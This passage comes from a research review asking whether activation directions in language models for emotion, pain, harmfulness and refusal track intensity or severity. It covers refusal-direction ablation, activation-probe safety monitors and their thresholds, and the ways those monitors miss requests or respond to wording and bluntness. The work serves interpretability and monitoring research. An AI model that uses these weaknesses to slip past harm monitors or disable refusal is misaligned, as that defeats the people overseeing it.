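Three more projects rebuilt the emotion directions in open models, but none repeated the numeric templates. They tested whether the directions are arranged like human emotions. In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 directions correlated with human ratings of the emotions' valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Numeric templates |
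|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Six, shown as curves |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | – | – | Expected sign in 19 of 24 curves |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 | Not tested |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| Gemma4-31B | Found, no correlation given | No clear match | Not tested |

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original most closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The arousal figure matched Claude's, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), the arousal correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.41 and 0.45 in the two models tested when Gemma wrote them, but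 was never above 0.21 when Apertus did. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma4-31B, the second axis ran from "serene" to "vindictive", which is closer to hostility than to arousal.

Even with good agreement here, we would learn little about intensity in the input. Agreement would mean that the direction for "outraged" lies further along some line than the one for "nostalgic", but the "outraged" reading might still be no higher for a stolen car than for a stolen sandwich.

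The replications show that a flat curve from the numeric test in a new model could just mean that activations were read at the wrong layer. Sofroniew and colleagues read them about two thirds of the way through Claude. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, valence was clearest in the first 16. With stories written by Apertus, it had almost vanished by layer 18, so reading two thirds of the way through would have missed it.

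Single-token readings can mislead as well. Hollowell located each direction's highest reading in ordinary documents. For at least 52% of the directions, it fell on a token that carries no concept of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the highest reading was on that word only 6.1% of the time.

### A pain direction in 25 models

Pain is promising for testing intensity because people routinely rate it from 0 to 10. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They count physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure as pain.

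The researchers compared 100 sentences about these kinds of pain with 100 controls, each sharing something with pain: threats without harm, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and plain neutral statements. Every sentence ends in "I feel:", and the researchers read the activation at the colon. They took the difference between the two groups' mean activations and then removed the main components of variation among the controls.

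The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 on freely worded sentences, 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences left out of the fitting, and 0.87 to 0.98 on sentences from a rigid template that changed only a word or two. The separation was about as good in small models as in large ones.

The most interesting control came afterwards. It consists of injuries that the text explicitly describes as painless, and it tests whether the direction picks up injury instead of pain. The researchers expressed all projections in standard deviations from the mean of the original 200 sentences:

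| Sentences | Average projection |
|---|---|
| Felt pain, first person | about +0.7 to +0.9 |
| Painless injury | about −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Felt pain, third person | −0.07 (mean of 25 models) |

Half of the 200 sentences are controls, so the controls must average about −0.7 to −0.9. In every model, the sentences about painless injuries fell between those about felt pain and all the other controls.

### What an in-between score means

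A true measure of pain intensity would give a description of a numbed wound the same score as a sentence about a train entering a station, because neither involves pain. The description instead scores between text about no pain and text about agony. This is a measurement error, and Tagliabue and colleagues accordingly treat injury as a minor confound.

This could have several causes. The direction may combine pain and injury, in which case a numbed wound would match only the injury part. The model may also not have finished processing the words "no pain" by the time it reaches the colon. The researchers favour this explanation because averaging over all tokens moves the painless injuries closer to the other controls. A third possibility is that the projection reflects the model's uncertainty about whether there is pain. The model usually continues these sentences with "nothing", but it still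 gives "pain" about 50 times the probability it does after an ordinary control.

The average projection can be intermediate even if no single sentence's projection is. Suppose the projection took only two values, +0.8 for "pain" and −0.8 for "no pain". If it wrongly gave +0.8 for 25% of the painless injuries, their average would be −0.4, and if it did so for 69%, the average would be +0.3, which are the two ends of the reported range. A histogram of the individual sentences' projections would show whether they are intermediate or split between two extremes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that static word embeddings also place painless injuries well below felt pain, so the ordering alone doesn't show that a model has understood the sentences.

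Changing "I" to "she" lowers the average projection from +0.84 to −0.07, more than half the distance to the controls, even though the pain is just as bad. Anyone comparing texts about different people would have to account for this, because a minor injury described in the first person might otherwise score higher than a serious one described in the third person.

In conversations the effect is more extreme. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short chats in 21 categories and measured the activation just before the model's reply. Chats in which the user mistreats the model averaged +0.43, neutral chats averaged −0.35, and chats in which the user is suffering averaged −0.60. Chats with users in physical pain, such as from a kidney stone or a broken arm, averaged −1.43, the lowest of any category, including casual chat.

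Wording can't fully explain the gap. When the researchers rewrote insults to the model so that users aimed them at themselves, the projection fell from +0.58 to +0.12, although the words were almost the same. The projection seems to depend heavily on whether the harm falls on whoever speaks next. This may make it useful for studying how models represent themselves, which was the researchers' aim, but it also makes it a poor measure of how much pain a conversation describes.

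### Mild against severe pain

No experiment in *The Pain Axis* compares mild pain with severe pain. The paper ranks categories of mistreatment by projection and calls the top ones the most painful. Gaslighting comes first at +0.85, repeated rejection scores +0.72, and tedious demands score only +0.05. The order is plausible, but there are no human ratings to check it against. Gaslighting might also score highest because its examples are the clearest cases of harm aimed at the listener.

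They also found that steering with larger multiples of the direction took the models' output from vague discomfort to declarations of worthlessness. This graded effect is on the output, and even there they describe thresholds. The output showed little visible change below a certain strength and broke down not far above it.

A direct test would be easy to write. The prompt "My knee pain is {X} out of ten. I feel:" varies the pain while keeping the speaker, the injury and the wording fixed. In "My knee pain relief is {X} out of ten. I feel:", a higher number means less pain, which controls for the size of the number. It would also help to vary pain separately from the severity of the injury, using examples such as a paper cut that stings terribly and a broken wrist that barely aches.

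The choice of controls for the pain direction could affect the result. The controls include fear and anger, so subtracting them removes much of what pain shares with those emotions. The cosine between the pain and fear directions is 0.12, but it rises to 0.58 if both directions are computed against neutral sentences. For pain and negative emotion, the same change raises the cosine from 0.21 to 0.77. In Llama 3.1 8B, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that the pain direction has a larger cosine with joy (0.24) than with anger (0.16). The inclusion of anger but not joy among the controls may help explain this.

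Severe pain is usually frightening and often infuriating. If fear and anger in a text somewhat lower its projection onto the pain direction, the projection could level off or even fall as pain gets worse, even in a model that represents severity perfectly well. The knee sentences are therefore worth running on both the original direction and one built against neutral sentences only. The second direction might better distinguish a dull ache from agony, although it would separate pain from fear less well.

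## Does a harmfulness direction distinguish mild harm from severe harm?

No published study appears to report how projections onto a harmfulness direction change from minor harm to catastrophic harm, so all the evidence is indirect. In many language models, such a direction does separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, and safety researchers use projections onto it as harm scores.

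### Poles without degrees

Researchers usually compute a harmfulness direction by contrasting requests that a chat model should refuse with requests that it should answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the mean activations for two such sets. Adding this difference to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely disabled refusal. It became known as the refusal direction, and other researchers soon used it to score how harmful a request is.

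As with the film reviews, the labels don't record degree, so a request for help with shoplifting gets the same label as one for help with a massacre. Mild harms are probably also rare in these datasets, because people who build safety benchmarks look for requests that a model clearly ought to refuse. A request for help inventing an excuse to skip a friend's wedding may not appear among either the harmful or the harmless examples.

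### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that the refusal direction isn't a harmfulness direction. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the earlier token, and by whether the model refused at the later one.

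To test the two directions causally, they added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where steering flipped 33% of replies. However, in a stricter version of the test that used random directions as controls, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies in Llama 3.1 8B.

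The token at which a direction is computed matters a great deal. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token. Computing both at the instruction token gave a cosine of 0.977, because the two contrasts used overlapping requests. A paper's name for its direction is therefore a poor guide to what the direction represents.

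The refusal direction may not track severity even if the harmfulness direction does, because refusal is a decision. Suppose a model rates harm from 0 to 10 and refuses anything above 2. It will refuse requests rated 3 and 9, so its projection onto the refusal direction could be the same for both, even if its projection onto the harmfulness direction were three times as high for the second. A flat refusal projection would therefore not show that the model does not represent severity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar flattening in outputs under steering, where refusal rates rose with steering strength and then levelled off, sooner for safety-related directions than for others.

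### Projections as harm scores

The two directions often get mixed up in practice. In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, presented a defence that picks out the parts of a conversation that reveal what the user wants. It projects several versions of this extract onto the refusal direction and treats the average as a harmfulness score. The system stops the model's reply if the score exceeds

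$$\tau = \bar{p}_{\text{benign}} + 2\,s_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\bar{p}_{\text{benign}}$ and $s_{\text{benign}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for a set of benign prompts. If those projections follow a normal distribution, only about 2.3% of benign prompts score above the threshold.

This calculation doesn't take severity into account. The threshold works well if few benign prompts score above it and few harmful ones score below it. Suppose benign projections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 2. If every harmful request projected to 6, the filter would be nearly flawless, and it wouldn't improve if a bombing projected to 12 instead. Projections that rose with severity could even make it worse, because the theft of a pen might project to 1.5 and be missed. A developer who picks the direction and layer that catch the largest number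 of harmful requests may therefore favour projections that vary less with severity.

A score of 6 means that a request is six standard deviations from the average benign prompt, not that it is twice as harmful as one that scores 3.

Other monitors have the same gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, trains linear probes on exchanges labelled 0 or 1 for harmful content. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks each prompt's cosine with a harm direction through the layers of a model. For harmful prompts, the cosine starts near zero, climbs steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or more, while for benign prompts it shows no steady trend. This rise is across layers, so it doesn't show whether more severe requests have higher cosines.

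### Six ways to fit a harm direction

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) compared six ways of finding a harm direction in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Three were fitted to 100 harmful and 100 everyday requests. The first was difference in means, the second optimised a direction so that projections onto it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, and the third did the same with angles instead of projections. The other three used no harmful examples: the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, the angle from the average of those prompts, and a random direction.

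| Method | Mean AUC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised projection | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Optimised angle | 0.962 | 61% |
| Methods without harmful examples | Below 0.78 | Below 5% |

The top three have almost the same AUC, but at a strict threshold they miss between 20% and 39% of harmful requests. Severity ratings would help show whether the projection is graded or on/off. If it's graded, most of the missed requests should be mild. If it's on/off, severe requests should be about as common among the missed requests as among the caught ones, provided that mild and severe requests are equally clear.

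The comparison also shows that quite different directions can detect harmfulness well. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer optimised one direction on the highest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens. He computed another as the difference in means at the last token. The two directions were about 73° apart at the same layer, but each had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when tested on the kind of activation used to find the other.

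Two directions can both separate harmful from harmless requests even when they are 73° apart. If one runs between the harmful and harmless averages, the other captures only cos 73°, or 29%, of the gap between them. But if the gap is eight standard deviations, 29% of it is still 2.3, enough for an AUC of about 0.95. The two directions may still rank harmful requests differently by severity. If harmful requests varied equally in every direction, their projections onto the two directions would have a correlation of just 0.29. Real activations don't vary so evenly, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower. If it is low, at most one of the two rankings can closely match human ratings of severity.

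*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that further training rotated a harm direction by up to 35°, yet probes kept similar AUCs on later versions of the model. A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable ranking among harmful requests, so if projections track severity in one version, it is worth checking that they still do in the next.

### Danger or register?

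The poles can also differ in ways unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a popular benchmark, all end in a full stop, while the everyday instructions he compared them with usually don't. Punctuation alone would have separated the two sets almost perfectly, so he removed it.

A stronger version of this worry is that the refusal direction mainly tracks register, meaning style and grammatical form. Refusals tend to be statements about the speaker ("I'm not able to help with that"), while helpful answers are often instructions ("Here are the steps"). A direction built from such phrases will include that difference. Varying form and danger separately can test whether the difference dominates. If "Tell me how to wash a dog" projects closer to "Tell me how to poison a dog" than to "Washing a dog takes ten minutes", the direction responds more to form than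 to danger.

The argument is strongest for directions built from stock phrases of refusal and agreement. It's weaker when both poles consist of instructions, as in Llorente-Saguer's study, because the poles then have much the same grammatical form. Vocabulary can still cause errors with these directions, though. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, a category that would include "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?"

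Differences in wording can be mistaken for differences in severity, because people may ask for different harms in different ways. If a benchmark's weapons prompts request instructions and its fraud prompts request draft emails, a direction that tracks only whether a prompt requests instructions will have higher projections on the weapons prompts, which will look like a difference in severity. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that harm projections also rise with how bluntly a request states its aim, even when the intent is the same. A severity test therefore has to hold both the form and the bluntness of requests constant.

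### One scale for many kinds of harm?

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, weapons and employment scams. Each probe was trained on ten prompts of its kind, with ten everyday prompts as the safe baseline. In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe directions. This seems to suggest that the model has one general harm scale.

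However, the shared baseline could produce much of this result. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for harm type $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ the average over all types, and $\mu_0$ the average for the harmless prompts. The difference in means for type $k$ is then

$$d_k = (\bar{\mu} - \mu_0) + (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})$$

The first bracket is identical for every type. If it has length 3 and each type's own part has length 1 at a right angle to it, the shared part makes up 90% of the squared length. The shared part includes harmfulness and everything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the baseline. Shah and colleagues trained probes instead of using difference in means, but the same reasoning roughly applies. In one layer, the weapons probe gave the word "the" a score of 0.94 out of 1. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% to 65% on benchmarks they weren't trained on.

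Zhao, Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmfulness directions varied between types of harm, more than refusal directions did. Both findings could be right, since directions can share a large component and still differ in the rest. The difference matters more for severity than for detection. If $s$ is severity, the projection for type $k$ might be

$$p = a_k + b_k s$$

Projections form a single severity scale only if the starting level $a_k$ and the slope $b_k$ are both similar across types of harm. If $a_k$ is much higher for weapons than for fraud, a request to carry an oversized penknife could have a larger projection than a request to empty a pension fund, even if projections rise with severity within each type. If $b_k$ is zero for some types, projections don't track severity within those types.

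### The nearest evidence

Reblitz-Richardson came closest to testing severity. He wrote sets of requests at five levels, keeping the wording as similar as possible. One set runs from planning a monthly budget to laundering money. OLMo-3-7B refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the harmful versions, from the lowest level to the highest. These rates would fit one refusal in six at three of the levels, which is too few to show a trend. GPT-OSS-20B's refusals were nearly all-or-nothing, with intermediate refusal rates on only 5.6% of harmful items.

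These are refusal rates, and the study doesn't report the harmfulness projection at each level. In the money example, the two lowest levels are innocent and only three involve wrongdoing, so much of the range covers the step from harmless to harmful.

Two other results concern degree but don't test a harmfulness direction. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) fitted linear probes to a ten-number profile of how people categorise texts morally. For care and harm, the best probe explained 34% of the variation on new texts (a correlation of about 0.58), but the profile isn't a severity rating. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a moderation model trained on severity labels had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for the middle level and 0.67 for severe harm. A model can evidently learn something about severity from text, though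 this one did worst on minor harm.

### A test for severity

A test can follow the design of the fear texts, using clearly harmful requests that differ only in how bad the outcome would be. Three frames illustrate the idea:

- "Help me cheat my aunt out of £… of her £10,000 savings"
- "Help me cheat my aunt, leaving her £… of her £10,000 savings"
- "Help me rig my colleague's chair so he …"

| Level | Money taken | Money left | Chair |
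|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (see below) | (see below) | rests his sore back |
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | spills his morning coffee |
| 2 | 3,000 | 7,000 | bruises his lower back |
| 3 | 7,000 | 3,000 | breaks his left arm |
| 4 | 9,900 | 100 | falls to his death |

Every request is a twelve-word instruction, and all are equally blunt about their aim. The two money columns describe the same losses with the numbers in opposite orders, to check for an effect of number size, as in the waterfall sentences. At level 0, the money request becomes "Help me teach my aunt to invest £… of her £10,000 savings", with each of the four sums in turn, and "rig" becomes "adjust" in the chair request.

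A full set might have 300 requests, with ten scenes for each of six types of harm, each written at five levels of severity. People should rate how bad the outcome would be if the plan worked and, separately, how sure they are that the user means harm. The set should exclude scenes in which that certainty rises with severity. Level 4 may not be equally severe in every scene, since a death is worse than the loss of £9,900. To put all the scenes on one scale, raters could compare them with fixed reference outcomes. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses four, from a ten-minute wait for an online service to the deaths of 100 people.

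Researchers should compute the harmfulness direction from a separate set of harmful and harmless requests, as the difference in means at the last token of the instruction. They should compute the refusal direction from requests the model refused and requests it accepted, at the last token before its reply. They should then project all 300 new requests onto both directions and record how often the model refuses each request. Base models would also be worth including. Llorente-Saguer found harm directions in them too, and because they have had no chat training, a graded response in them couldn't be a by-product of refusal training.

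The three steps between levels 1 and 4 matter most, because any working detector will show a rise from 0 to 1. With 60 scenes, the more severe version must project higher in at least 39 for a sign test to give a p-value below 0.05. A rise at all three steps, in both money columns and within most types of harm, would be evidence that the projection tracks severity. The evidence would be stronger if the rise remained among requests that the model always refuses, since the decision is the same for all of them.

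Evidence against gradation would be a large jump from level 0 to level 1 followed by three flat steps, in scenes where people see clear differences in severity. If exactly 30 of the 60 scenes rise at a step, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 38% to 62%, so a weak gradient would still be possible. Other patterns would point to other explanations:

| Pattern above level 0 | Likely explanation |
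|---|---|
| Harm projection rises, refusal projection stays flat | Graded judgement, on/off decision |
| Harm projection rises with the sum in both money columns | The direction tracks the number |
| Harm projection rises only in chair-type scenes | The direction tracks words such as "death" |
| Harm projection rises within types, but the types start at different heights | Several severity scales instead of one |

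The scenes are artificial, so a positive result would need a second test on more natural requests. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) uses prompts about hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm that trained annotators wrote at four severity levels. *SciHazard* (2026) grades scientific queries from 1 to 5. Neither grading depends on whether a model refuses, so both are suitable for comparing the two directions.

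## Could word associations alone produce the gradient?

A projection can rise as inputs go from mild to severe even if the model hasn't computed how bad the situation is. "Terrified" appears near "screaming" and "nightmare" more often than "uneasy" does, and these associations might be enough to rank the two words by intensity. Static word embeddings show how well associations alone can do this, because they give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. "Crushing" therefore has the same vector in "a crushing defeat" and "crushing garlic".

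### Ranking objects by single words

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested whether GloVe, a static word embedding, could order objects the way people do. To get a direction for size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. They projected the vectors for animal names onto this direction. The study covered nine categories, including animals, clothing and first names, and 17 features, such as size, danger and wealth. For each of 52 combinations of category and feature, 25 people rated the same items.

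The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 combinations had correlations above 0.5. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. Projecting onto only one end of a scale gave a median correlation of 0.06, so both poles were necessary.

The 0.94 correlation is weak evidence of a graded response, because the list had 20 male names, 20 female names and only 10 unisex ones. The preprint, *Semantic projection* (2018), reports a better test, which removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 31 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, while the agreement between raters fell from 0.80 to 0.66. The projections therefore order the middle of the scale too, about as well as the noisier ratings there allow, so a graded projection doesn't require contextual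 processing.

*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) shows a GloVe ranking of 13 animals by size that contains odd mistakes. The ant ranks third largest, above the seal. The mammoth ranks first, ahead of the whale, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning "huge".

Activations from two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, did no better on these ratings than GloVe word vectors. Across object properties, antonym directions put 64% of pairs in the right order with GloVe, 64% with BERT and 57% with RoBERTa. But Erk and Apidianaki averaged each word's activations over many sentences, which removes much of what context contributes. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about whole sentences, where context can change how intense a word is.

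### Static embeddings in four published analyses

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz applied the same idea to published claims about language models. He repeated four analyses in which researchers had decoded information from a model's activations, but used static embeddings in place of the activations and kept everything else as close to the original as possible. He represented each name, sentence or story as the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order.

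| What the researchers predicted | Measure | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death of historical figures | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain or control, free wording | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain or control, rigid template | AUC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Which of 12 emotions a story depicts | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | Not run on the same stories |

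R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for. The places and figures come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which treated accurate predictions as evidence that Llama-2 has the ingredients of a world model. Static embeddings reach more than half that accuracy without a model processing the name.

On the freely worded pain sentences, a classifier using only surface features such as keywords reached an AUC of 0.73, so static embeddings close about half of the gap between keywords and language models. In static embeddings, the pain direction's overlap with the fear direction also depends on the controls. The cosine between the two is close to zero in the original construction and 0.54 to 0.61 when both directions use neutral sentences as controls. The language models show much the same pattern, which therefore needn't reflect anything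 they compute.

Anthropic's emotion stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same prompt. The prompt bans naming the emotion, which removes "desperate" from a story but leaves words about the arrest, the lost job and the departing wife, and those words appear in similar contexts to "desperate". Even a direction computed from the emotion words' own vectors, without any stories, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. In a collection of Reddit comments, excluding every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

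The pain and emotion tests only check whether a feeling is present, but static embeddings can also rank feelings by degree. Barenholtz notes that Hollis and colleagues had already recovered human ratings of valence and arousal from such embeddings in 2017.

Hollowell found something similar when he repeated the emotion analysis on the fixed token vectors that enter Gemma 2 27B before its first layer. The main component of the emotion directions already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 two thirds of the way through the model. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18 at the start and 0.67 later, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build a representation of arousal in its layers. That may be too strong, because the 0.18 is for whichever component came second, and a direction built from calm and exciting words might correlate much better with the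 ratings. Liu and colleagues found such a direction in the fixed token vectors of six other models.

### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

The language models still predict places and dates much better than static embeddings do. Barenholtz asked whether the extra accuracy comes from sorting items into the right country or century, or from ordering them correctly within it. The same question arises for a fear direction, which might separate frightened texts from other texts without ordering the frightened ones by how intense the fear is.

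Sorting places into countries is enough to predict their coordinates well. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's latitude predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removed all ordering within countries.

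To measure the ordering within groups directly, he subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. The correlations were poor for every representation, and he concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting.

Low correlations within groups don't always support that conclusion, however, because the groups are narrow. A century is a small part of a range of nearly 2,800 years, and Llama's median error is 95 years. Suppose the predictions rise evenly with the true value and have random errors unrelated to the groups. If $w$ is the share of the true variation that lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be about

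$$r_w = \sqrt{\frac{w R^2}{w R^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

$w$ is 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and only 0.004 for year of death. The table compares Barenholtz's correlations with the values this formula gives for an even gradient. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

| Ordering within groups | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude within countries, observed | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
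| Latitude, even gradient | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Longitude within countries, observed | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Longitude, even gradient | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Year of death within centuries, observed | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Year of death, even gradient | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The correlations for years are almost exactly what a noisy but perfectly even timeline would produce, so they're no evidence that the models merely sort people into centuries. The correlations for places are all lower than noise alone would explain, GloVe's by the largest proportion, so Barenholtz's interpretation holds up there.

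Llama's activations do contain the finer ordering, even for places. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The original probe had to fit all places at once, so the large differences between countries presumably dominated its weights. Similarly, projections onto a fear direction built from calm and terrified texts could be nearly the same for all frightened texts, even when the texts' activations differ with the degree of fear.

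Some of the remaining gap between static embeddings and language models comes from ambiguous names, since averaged word vectors don't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached an R² of 0.79 on coordinates, matching Pythia, and 0.80 on year of death, matching Llama. The comparison favours the static vectors, because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for them but only the name for the language models. Llama was still much more precise about places, with a median error of about 760 km, against 2,450 km for the article vectors.

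### Where language models keep a lead

Tagliabue and colleagues answered the challenge in the October 2026 version of their paper. They built the pain direction from four static embeddings and confirmed that it separates pain from the controls, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. But it lacked other properties of the language models' direction:

| | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
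| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user | +1.03 | −0.44 to +0.30 |
| First-person pain | +0.84 | +0.68 to +0.73 |
| Third-person pain | −0.07 | +0.29 to +1.15 |
| Cosine between directions from free and templated sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |

Vocabulary can't easily explain the drop from first to third person, because the sentences differ in little besides their pronouns. The very low score for users in physical pain is weaker evidence against word associations, because three of the four embeddings also rank that category last or second to last among the 21. Neither result concerns how severe the pain is.

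In Barenholtz's results, static pain directions built from the free sentences only weakly separated pain from descriptions of intense positive experiences, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the language models' directions separated the two in every model. A static direction may therefore respond partly to strong feeling of any kind. If so, projections onto it could rise from a dull ache to agony without measuring pain specifically.

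Barenholtz's analysis also doesn't cover steering results, because a static embedding doesn't generate text. Those results could still have a lexical explanation. Sun and colleagues propose that steering along valence and arousal changes how often a model refuses because refusal and compliance words lie in different regions of that space. Adding the direction makes one set of words more probable and the other less so.

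The best evidence against a purely lexical gradient is the kind of prompt in which only a number changes, such as the Tylenol message. Barenholtz sets these prompts aside as untestable with averaged vectors, and the arithmetic shows why. If a text has $n$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its projection is

$$p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot \hat{d}$$

In an average of word associations, changing 500 to 8000 changes only one term, and by the same amount whether the text is about Tylenol or vitamin C. The average therefore can't capture how the number and the drug interact. It can still rise if "8000" happens to appear in more alarming contexts than "500", so a single rising curve doesn't rule out word associations.

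### Controls for word associations

The easiest control is to repeat the measurement with a static embedding such as GloVe, building the direction from the same poles, projecting the same texts and computing the same statistics for neighbouring levels. In the fear set, GloVe's projections will probably rise along the lift sentences, but they should track the levels of the creak sentences less well.

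Suppose a language model's projections correlate with the ratings at 0.70, GloVe's at 0.50, and the two sets of projections with each other at 0.60. The partial correlation, which is what remains between the model's projections and the ratings after allowing for GloVe's, is then

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.50 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.60^2)}} \approx 0.58$$

If GloVe instead reached 0.65 and correlated with the model's projections at 0.90, only 0.35 would remain. When the baseline is strong, these texts can't establish whether the language model relies on word associations. Also running Hollowell's version, which uses the model's own input vectors, would remove differences in training text and in how the two methods split words.

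Matching the vocabulary goes further. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested whether probes can detect moral wrongs using pairs of sentences that share the morally loaded verb, so that only fairly neutral words differ. A classifier based on individual words got about 60% right, and the probes did 20 to 28 percentage points better than such baselines. For intensity, it's possible to hold every word constant:

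- "The spider was on the ceiling, one sticker on my desk and another on my neck."
- "The spider was on my desk, one sticker on the ceiling and another on my neck."
- "The spider was on my neck, one sticker on my desk and another on the ceiling."

These three sentences contain the same words, so any average of their static word vectors is also the same. If the fear projection rises from the first sentence to the third, the model must have combined information about the spider and its location. If the researcher reads the activation at the last token, all three sentences need the same ending, such as "I feel:".

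When Radwan and colleagues replaced every content word in their nine stories with an invented one, the resulting direction's AUC for sentiment fell from above 0.83 to 0.52. This rules out sentence structure as the source of the direction, but it doesn't rule out word associations, because a method based purely on them would fail in the same way.

Numbers whose meaning reverses provide an equally strict test. The waterfall sentences are identical except for the last word, "high" or "away". With averaged vectors, the gap between the two versions at a given number $X$ is

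$$p_{\text{high}}(X) - p_{\text{away}}(X) = \frac{1}{12}\,(v_{\text{high}} - v_{\text{away}}) \cdot \hat{d}$$

This gap doesn't depend on the number, so it is the same at 2 metres as at 400. If the projection tracks fear, the gap should instead be negative at 2 metres and positive at 400. Using the gap also cancels any effect of the number itself, such as how many digits it has.

Comparing fear with other emotions can test whether the projection follows fear or just strong language. For example, threats to shut a model down averaged +0.70 on Tagliabue and colleagues' fear direction but only +0.23 on their pain direction. A researcher could also write scenes of grief at five levels of intensity and project them onto the fear direction. If the projection rises as steeply for grief as for fear, it is tracking something broader, such as distress. Static embeddings can tell 12 emotions apart,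 so passing this control doesn't rule out word associations. The control works best on texts with matched vocabulary.

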